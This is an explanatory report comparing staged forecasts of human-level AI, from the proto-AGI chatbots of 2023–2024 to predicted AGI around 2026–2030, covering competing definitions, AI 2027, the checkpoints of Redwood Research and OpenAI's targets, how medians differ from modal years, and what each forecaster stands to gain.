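# Forecasts of staged progress to human-level AI, from the early general systems of 2023–2024 to 2026–2030

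## What do these forecasts predict, and what counts as human-level AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. The goal goes back to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which began AI as a field. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the phrase to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, and credit Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising it among computer scientists in 2001. Some forecasters now expect AGI between about 2026 and 2030. Many of them publish staged forecasts, which give dates for a series of capability levels on the way to AGI as well as for AGI itself.

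A typical series starts with the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, informally called proto-AGI, meaning AI that handles many kinds of task but is worse than skilled people at most of them. The next stage is agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. After that the forecasters expect AI that can replace programmers, then AI that can do AI research, and finally AI that matches experts at nearly all mental work. The order affects the predicted dates, because AI that can program and do research might help build better AI faster.

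The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about the coming years at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It is told in dated chapters, and superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In the chapter for mid-2025, coding agents take instructions over office chat and sometimes save their users days of work, while AI personal assistants are slow to gain users.

### Why forecasters use stages

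A forecast that consists of one distant date gives nobody a reason to change their mind until the date comes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and offered very little that anyone could check sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from autumn 2025, is an attempt to supply the missing stages by working backward. If powerful AI finishes training in March 2027, then AI should be able to do virtually all AI research by February 2027 and all research engineering by December 2026. Earlier still, AI should make the company's research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026, almost three times by June and 1.8 times by March. A sceptic of Anthropic's date could therefore start checking a full year ahead. (Redwood Research,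 an AI safety group, got these dates mostly by squeezing the sequence in *AI 2027* into 60% of its length. It put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.)

A missed stage counts more against the final date if the forecaster assumed fairly smooth progress, as Redwood Research did. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough can be wrong about every early stage and still be right about the last one.

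AI can also reach a predicted stage without having the effect that made the stage important. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true and that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% at a time when it probably wrote most of the code they committed. The speedup is a better checkpoint because it would bring later stages closer.

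### The definitions

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI on both depth and breadth. Their performance levels run from Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th) and Exceptional (the 99th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so an AI's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system counts as "Competent AGI" when it performs at the Competent level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They do not define "most", but expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%.

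Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions of AGI on their scale, and these vary widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because of their breadth. That corresponds to Emerging AGI, which is roughly the same as proto-AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place this definition at Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. Most older definitions fit best at Competent AGI. A forecast of "AGI" made in 2023 could therefore refer to systems already on sale or to far more capable ones.

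OpenAI drew up its own five-level scale in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels from an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. According to Quartz, Reasoners solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and Agents can act for a user for several days. Innovators can help with invention, and Organizations can do the work of a whole organisation. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, belongs on this scale. The levels describe kinds of activity and mostly leave out how well the AI performs them, so an agent that works for three days but fails at its tasks would arguably qualify for the third level. The fifth level describes more than any single person can do.

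Anthropic's "powerful AI" is a much more demanding standard. Amodei described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use everything a remote worker can use, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research turned this description into a testable prediction. Powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, virtually all the scientific research that can be done remotely at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The prediction has failed if AI clearly can do none of these by the start of July 2027.

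The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has largely given up the word AGI in favour of narrower milestones. Three of them matter most here:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The technical version, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is that the AI working alone would be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI. It may use 5% of the company's computing power.
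- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** This is an Automated Coder that also has the "research taste" of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and learning from experiments. Its taste would match that of a company whose human researchers were all as skilled as the top one. The taste part may use 1% of the company's computing power.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group mostly keeps "AGI" as a loose label for the whole bundle of milestones, though Lifland and colleagues use it to mean TED-AI in their charts of how the group's forecasts have changed. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must manage any tenth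 of them on half of the country's AI computing power.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on a century of statistical work on mental tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. An AI that is perfect at everything else but cannot retain anything new would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economic value, so the score does not directly predict which jobs AI could take over.

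The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys hundreds of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who improve with AI's help do not raise it. This full definition is the one to use, although a footnote to the same article has a looser and in one respect harder version, "top human performance on the vast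 majority of non-physical work tasks".

| Definition | Physical work | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (2023) | Not required | No limit | Part of performance, with no error rate |
| OpenAI's five levels (2024) | Not mentioned | No limit | Not mentioned |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Not required, though it can direct experiments remotely | No price, but enough computing power for millions of copies | Skill above the best humans, with no error rate |
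| Automated Coder | Not required | 5% of the company's computing power | Implied: good enough to replace the coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not required | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding | Implied: judgement equal to the best researcher's |
| TED-AI | Not required (remote jobs only) | Any tenth of remote jobs on half of US AI computing power | Implied: good enough to do whole jobs |
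| Ten-ability AGI (2025) | Not required | No limit, though speed counts | Made-up facts lower the score |
| LEAP's AGI (2026) | Not required | At most five times human labour | Implied: better than a 90th-percentile professional |

None of these definitions requires a robot or sets a maximum error rate. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are similar, but they can classify the same system differently. An AI that did 90% of the tasks in every office job, but not the rest, would pass LEAP's test on tasks, but it would not be a TED-AI if it could not fully automate any job. An AI that fully automated 95% of remote jobs but was hopeless at one profession would be a TED-AI but fail LEAP's test. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, whereas a TED-AI need not be released. Morris and colleagues likewise argue for judging a system by its potential, not by whether it has been deployed, because legal and social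 obstacles can delay its release long after it is capable.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that could beat people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap has more to do with how the respondents read the questions than with AI.

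*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and proposes dropping the term "AGI". It argues that abilities arrive unevenly, so there is no clear point at which AGI arrives, and an AI could threaten national security without qualifying because it cannot fold clothes. The paper recommends watching for three specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This is a good objection to forecasts whose only milestone is AGI, but it has much less force against staged forecasts. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is very nearly the same as fully autonomous AI research, and people could recognise it without agreeing on what AGI is.

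The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months. It describes them as falsifiable and grades them in public a year later, with these results so far: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has nine new ones, one of which reads in full "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. On Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view, that prediction came true four years early. On LEAP's definition, a company would have to be selling the system, and on the ten-ability definition, a system with a poor memory might not qualify. The prediction also leaves open whether a company must release the AI or only build it. No grader could mark it wrong without first choosing a definition. Another prediction on the same page, that an autonomous AI team setting its own agenda will beat human-led research on AI models when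 both have equal time and computing power, covers some of the same ground and is far easier to grade.

### Median, mode and conditions

Even with a definition settled, "2027" can mean different things. A forecaster's modal year is the single most likely one. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the thing has happened. For AI the median usually comes later, because a technology can arrive only a little sooner than expected but can arrive very much later. Suppose that somebody holds these beliefs at the start of 2027:

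| AGI arrives in | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, yet this person thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The mean is useless here because it depends on what "later" means, and it does not exist if "never" has any chance at all. If 2027 passes without AGI, the remaining chances add up to 75%, and dividing each by 0.75 brings the total back to 100%, with about 27% for 2028, 20% for 2029 and 13% for 2030. The running total now passes 50% in 2030, so the median has slipped by a year although the forecaster has learned nothing except that 2027 passed without AGI. Some of the slippage that critics mock in AI forecasts is harmless in this way, but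 repeated slips of more than a year per year are not.

This confusion occurs in practice. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Real forecasts can also be far more lopsided than the invented one. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070, as Lifland and colleagues report. His 10% date is less than three years before his median, while his 90% date is more than forty years after it.

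Some dates are also conditional. LEAP's panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then gave a year assuming that this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption. The unconditional median is later because it must allow for the other 20%. It falls around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). This estimate is rough because medians from a whole panel do not combine exactly, but it shows that quoting 2050 without its condition makes the experts' forecast seem several years earlier than it was.

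The AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues announced this in August 2026 and admitted that they had been unclear about it. Their supporting documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had been assuming none. To turn such a forecast into an unconditional prediction, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by some date if nobody slows things down. If the reader thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut that chance to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so the median falls after that date.

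The condition also makes the forecast harder to grade. If a treaty halted training for five years, the forecast would no longer apply, but it wouldn't have been proven wrong. If one company paused briefly, people could disagree about whether that counted as a slowdown, and a forecaster who had missed a date would have a motive to say it did. The AI Futures Project is itself trying to bring about a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that developing superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

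## Which forecasts put dates on the stages, and where do they differ?

Most well-known forecasts of AGI give a single date. Only a few forecasters also describe the years before it in enough detail for readers to check their predictions along the way.

### Single dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made the oldest prediction still in circulation. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Legg's date is a year earlier than Kurzweil's, but his forecast is less definite because he thinks AGI is equally likely not to arrive by then.

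Anthropic's date is the most official of the single dates, but the company has stated it with varying confidence. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, says powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" but warns that it could take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic cited that essay on its website and wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its formal submission to the US government, dated 6 March (Anthropic, 2025), uses the softer wording "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Yet the submission's introduction says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

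These statements are compatible, but they are different forecasts. Someone who thought powerful AI had a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027 could agree with the submission's "could" but not with the website's "expect". When Redwood Research tried to test the prediction, it found that some of Anthropic's phrases suggested a probability above 50% and others closer to 25%, so it used about 50% as a working assumption. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats the earlier definition of powerful AI word for word. According to Fortune (2026), the essay put the arrival of powerful AI as soon as one to two years away, or early 2027 to early 2028.

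Anthropic gave no official stages. The closest substitute is Amodei's forecast for AI-written code. Redwood Research reports that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 and said it might be writing essentially all of it by around March 2026.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has usually given later dates than the heads of rival companies. Lockwood, who keeps a page of AGI predictions, quotes him as saying that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. In January 2025 Hassabis said it was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 to 2030. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given some of the earliest dates. TIME reported in January 2025 that Musk and Amodei had both said AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Neither Hassabis nor Musk gave a series of earlier milestones leading up to these dates.

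### The written scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first detailed scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The scenario is a history of the next five years. He wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued year by year. He expected the real world to diverge from the scenario quickly.

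In the story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic. Excitement peaks in 2023, but most of the new apps don't work because AI goes off track during long tasks and drifts into gibberish. The excitement fades in 2024. In 2025 researchers combine a large language model with the kind of training used for game-playing AI, and the result plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technique produces assistants that can do serious economic work, though economic growth has not sped up by then.

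The story stops there, before AI can replace programmers or researchers. Kokotajlo had meant to continue all the way to AGI, and later admitted that he had "chickened out". But he did have a date in mind. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for AGI at the time was 2029. He therefore expected only about three years between the first really useful assistants and AI that could do nearly all mental work. (Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 story had come out almost entirely right.)

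Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to a list of AI predictions by jdinkla, he forecasts superintelligence in 2028–2029, about one to two years after AGI, which puts AGI at roughly 2027. The gap is short because he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and so speeds up its own improvement.

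*AI 2027* is built around the same mechanism, but with a date and a number for each step. Its main measure is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the fictional company OpenBrain makes as much progress on its algorithms in one month as it would in three months without AI. The multiplier leaves out progress that comes from buying more chips, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of the total. The sequence in Kokotajlo and colleagues runs as follows:

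| Date in the story | Best AI at OpenBrain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Very fast at clearly specified coding, bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost as good as top experts at research engineering, with the research taste of a 25th-percentile company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Same AI in greater numbers; most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
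| September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |

By December 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. (The milestone list in *AI 2027* has the superhuman researcher in August, a month before the chapter that introduces it.)

The superhuman coder of April 2025 is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder that the group adopted later. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) say a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An Automated Coder only has to match the productivity of the existing coding staff, so the dates for the two milestones are not directly comparable.

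Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't all expect events to go as fast as they do in their story. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median was 2027 in January 2024 but had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because work by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded Kokotajlo that benchmark scores overstate how close AI is to doing real jobs. The group left the story in 2027 because it was still the single most likely year.

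The group's individual forecasts in April 2025 were further apart than the single story suggests. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, three years after Kokotajlo's. For the superhuman coder alone, the published medians and 80% ranges were:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

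Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters worked on the supporting research, not on the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues were much less sure of the second half of the story than of the first. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they thought events might go up to about five times faster or slower than they had written. At five times slower, the story's 2027 progress would take until the end of 2031.

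### OpenAI's targets

Only some of Altman's forecasts from 2025 have dates. In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The same month, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and called AGI "a very sloppy term". TIME reported both statements.

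In June 2025, Altman set out a loose sequence in *The Gentle Singularity*. Agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that could work out new insights would "likely" follow in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" follow in 2027. This is the only one of the staged forecasts that gives robots a separate step. Altman also described the use of current AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but gave no date for full recursive self-improvement.

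In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki warned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

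Press reports leave OpenAI's confidence unclear. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as calling the September date "plausible", while The Information, covering the same livestream, described "very specific" predictions of what OpenAI expected to have. A target also differs from a forecast, because a company can put more staff and chips into meeting a target and may have some freedom to decide what counts as success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that people can give clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the goal by its own measurements, and it kept March 2028 as the date for the full researcher.

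### The dates side by side

Hobbyists have their own forecast, in which proto-AGI arrives in 2023 or 2024 and AGI between about 2026 and 2030. It has no single author and no agreed definitions. In a forum thread called *Proto-AGI/First Generation AGI News and Discussions*, one poster expected that by 2024 at the latest, AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The same poster expected personal assistants like Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*, by 2025. These are guesses without reasoning behind them, though the stages come in much the same order as in the professional forecasts.

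A dash means that the forecaster gave no date for the stage.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Proto-AGI | Working agents | Automated coding | Automated AI research | Human level at nearly all mental work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2005) | – | – | – | – | Around 2029 |
| Legg | – | – | – | – | 50% by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (August 2021) | 2022–2023 | 2026 | – | – | Not in the story; median 2029 |
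| Hobbyist forum | By 2024 | 2025 | – | – | 2026–2030 |
| Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | – | – | – | About 2027 | About 2027 |
| Musk (by January 2025) | – | – | – | – | Possibly by 2026 |
| Hassabis (January 2025) | – | – | – | – | Probably 2028–2030 |
| Anthropic (March 2025) | – | – | Essentially all code by about March 2026 (Amodei) | – | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Already here | Mid-2025, but unreliable | March 2027 in the story; medians 2028–2030 | August 2027 in the story | Late 2027 in the story; medians 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
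| Altman and OpenAI (2025) | – | 2025 | – | Intern by September 2026, researcher by March 2028 | Probably by January 2029 |

The right-hand column mixes several standards. Musk's date is for AI that outsmarts people, while Anthropic's is for AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Amodei's coding entry refers to the share of code that AI writes, a much weaker standard than replacing programmers.

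### Which stage is slow

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the slow stage is getting from chatbots to agents. Chatbots are popular by 2023, but useful assistants take until 2026. By 2025, forecasters had mostly stopped arguing about this stage and were disagreeing about the step from AI that codes well on tests to AI that can do a programmer's whole job.

*Timelines Forecast* is unusually helpful here because Lifland and Jurkovic broke that step into seven gaps and had each forecaster estimate every gap separately. They started from the point where AI has mastered RE-Bench, a set of short AI-research tasks with automatic scoring. The unit is months of progress at the speed of 2024, before any help from better AI. Three of the gaps account for much of the disagreement:

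| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing coding tasks that take a person about a month | 16 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |

The FutureSearch forecasters had the latest median date overall, and yet they were the most optimistic of the three about long tasks. Their doubts concerned messy ones. In their view an AI that could code for a month with clear instructions and automatic tests would still be a year and a half of ordinary progress away from coping without them, while Jurkovic thought three months would do. They also allowed 14.7 months for unforeseen difficulties, against Jurkovic's three. When all seven estimates are added up, FutureSearch's come to about 75 months and Jurkovic's to about 33. (Adding medians in this way is only approximate, and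 every estimate had a very wide range.)

Companies can settle this disagreement by watching how their AI performs on tasks for which nobody has written tests in advance. Redwood Research took a position between these two. It thought that, at the pace of progress in late 2025, AI was unlikely to go from mastering benchmarks such as RE-Bench to fully automating a company's engineering in less than a year, but that it could plausibly do so in a few years.

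For the next step, from coding to research, the forecasts again differ by more than their dates suggest. It takes five months in *AI 2027*, while OpenAI allowed 18 months between its intern and its researcher. The intern is weaker than a superhuman coder, which explains some of the extra time. But OpenAI's official target is also easier than the later-stage milestone in *AI 2027*, despite having a later date. OpenAI describes its automated researcher as working under human supervision, whereas the AI of September 2027 in the story is better than any human researcher, and its human colleagues can barely follow what it does.

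### How much progress speeds up

The forecasts differ most on acceleration. *AI 2027* includes two kinds, and readers can estimate roughly how many years each one takes off the timeline.

The first comes before the superhuman coder. METR, a group that measures what AI can do, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from a time horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success and assumed that a superhuman coder would need a bit more than one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 4,000 half-hours, which is almost exactly 12 doublings. They set the first doubling at four months and made each one 15% easier than the last. If that means 15% less time, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.4, then 2.9 and so on, and all 12 take

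4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15 ≈ 23 months.

If the 12 doublings start in April 2025 and get faster, they end in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story. If every doubling took four months, they would take 48 months and end in April 2029. At seven months per doubling, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, they would end in 2032. The assumption that doublings get faster therefore makes the forecast date at least two years earlier.

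Kokotajlo and colleagues had three reasons for it. First, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Second, they expected AI to do part of the research by then. Third, the doublings had already become faster since 2024. The analogy with people may not hold for AI, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that the third reason depends on few data points.

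The second kind of acceleration comes after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that human researchers without AI help would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They then assumed that AI would make this work 5 times faster at the start of the step and 25 times faster by the end. The step would take 8.4 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and 1.7 months at a constant 25. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, it takes about four months, or five in their story. Without help from AI, the same step would last from March 2027 until autumn 2030.

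Nearly everything in the story after March 2027 therefore depends on the multiplier. Research needs more than programmers, because experiments take time and chips, and somebody has to choose which ones to run. *AI 2027* makes a large allowance for this. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but they make algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

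Redwood Research accepts that automated research will probably bring a very large speedup, but disagrees about when. It argued that AI can make engineers much faster without greatly changing the overall pace of progress, and that the large speedup comes only when AI is more capable. This matters most for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which would have required a very large speedup during 2026 or a breakthrough of a kind that Redwood Research thinks happens about once a decade.

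Other forecasters expect much more time between human-level AI and the next stage. In December 2024 Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less", with "a long continuation" before superintelligence. Kurzweil's two dates are 16 years apart. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so Kurzweil and Kokotajlo could agree on AGI in 2029 and still expect very different progress in 2030.

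### How much of the gap is only definition

Some of the differences come from how forecasters define their terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Altman announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045, 19 years later, mostly because he defines the word differently. He means an unmistakable break, after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict, while Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal.

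The word "weak" can have a similar effect. *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes one for November 2026 from the physicist Max Tegmark. He noted that the expected wait for "weak AGI" on the forecasting site Metaculus had fallen from 20 years to three years over 18 months. Weak AGI is much closer to proto-AGI than to anything in the right-hand column of the table.

Definitions also explain part of the gap between Anthropic's forecast and *AI 2027*. Anthropic's nickname for powerful AI is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *AI 2027* uses the same phrase for what OpenBrain has in June 2027. If that phrase is the standard, the story runs only a few months behind Anthropic's forecast. But removing OpenBrain's remaining human researchers in June would still slow its research by half. Redwood Research uses a stricter reading, under which powerful AI can do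 virtually all AI research without people. The story doesn't meet that standard until August or September.

But definitions can't explain why some forecasters' dates are so much earlier than others'. If they did, the forecasters with the most demanding standards would have the latest dates, yet Anthropic has one of the most demanding standards and one of the earliest dates. Hassabis, whose standard is AI with all the cognitive abilities people have, expected to wait at least a year longer than Anthropic, and possibly much longer, because they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

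Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in forecasters' confidence. Lifland's 80% range for the superhuman coder began in 2026, but his median was 2030. He could truthfully have written that a superhuman coder "could emerge as soon as 2026", and a newspaper could have listed him among the most aggressive forecasters. The phrase "as soon as" describes the early end of a forecast's range, but readers often take it for the middle.

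### What the forecasters stand to gain

Almost everyone in the table benefits if people believe AGI is near. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when Altman made the January 2025 statements. TIME reported that the company had projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and expected no profit before 2029, so it needed investors who would wait. OpenAI also had a contractual interest in what counted as AGI, because under its agreement with Microsoft at the time, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved it. The agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors, and left the final decision on whether it had been achieved to the reasonable discretion of OpenAI's board.

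That clause gave Microsoft the opposite interest. In the same article, TIME quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who found categorical statements about AGI "over the top". He may well have been right, but his company had a stake in the question, as Altman's did.

Anthropic's forecast appeared in a document that asked the government for tighter controls on chip exports to China, another 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI assistance for federal employees wherever they process text, images, audio or video. All these requests are more persuasive if powerful AI is two years away, and some would help Anthropic sell its products or hold off competitors. The document also proposed letting the government require safety tests of companies like Anthropic, which is harder to explain as salesmanship. Musk and Hassabis each lead a competing company, Aschenbrenner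 went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI, and Kurzweil has written several books around his dates.

The AI Futures Project sells no AI, but it campaigns for a slowdown, which seems more urgent if the date is near. However, its members have published their probabilities and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Lifland also has a reputation to protect, as he ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the research organisation RAND. Redwood Research works on AI safety and would also seem more important if AGI were imminent, but it thought Anthropic's date very unlikely.

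The FutureSearch forecasters, who neither train leading AI models nor campaign for a slowdown, had the latest median date for the superhuman coder. Having a stake may lead people to forecast earlier dates, or people who work closely with AI may see its progress sooner than outsiders do. A comparison with three outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations.

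## How close to human level were the systems of 2023 and 2024, and how close are those of 2026?

Most of the staged forecasts put proto-AGI in 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fits the description well. It would attempt nearly any task that could be described in words, but it did most of them worse than a professional would. Some researchers thought this already counted as AGI. The same argument recurred in 2026 over much stronger systems.

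### The argument over GPT-4

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave an early version of GPT-4 problems it was unlikely to have seen before, which a model that had only memorised its training text should fail to solve. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the model could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. However, their tests were informal, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor.

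Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), arguing that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI and that people would recognise this decades later. They admitted that the chatbots invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but their argument was about generality, which they treated as separate from skill. Agüera y Arcas repeated this argument to Musser in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He said that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and it can then take on tasks nobody trained it for.

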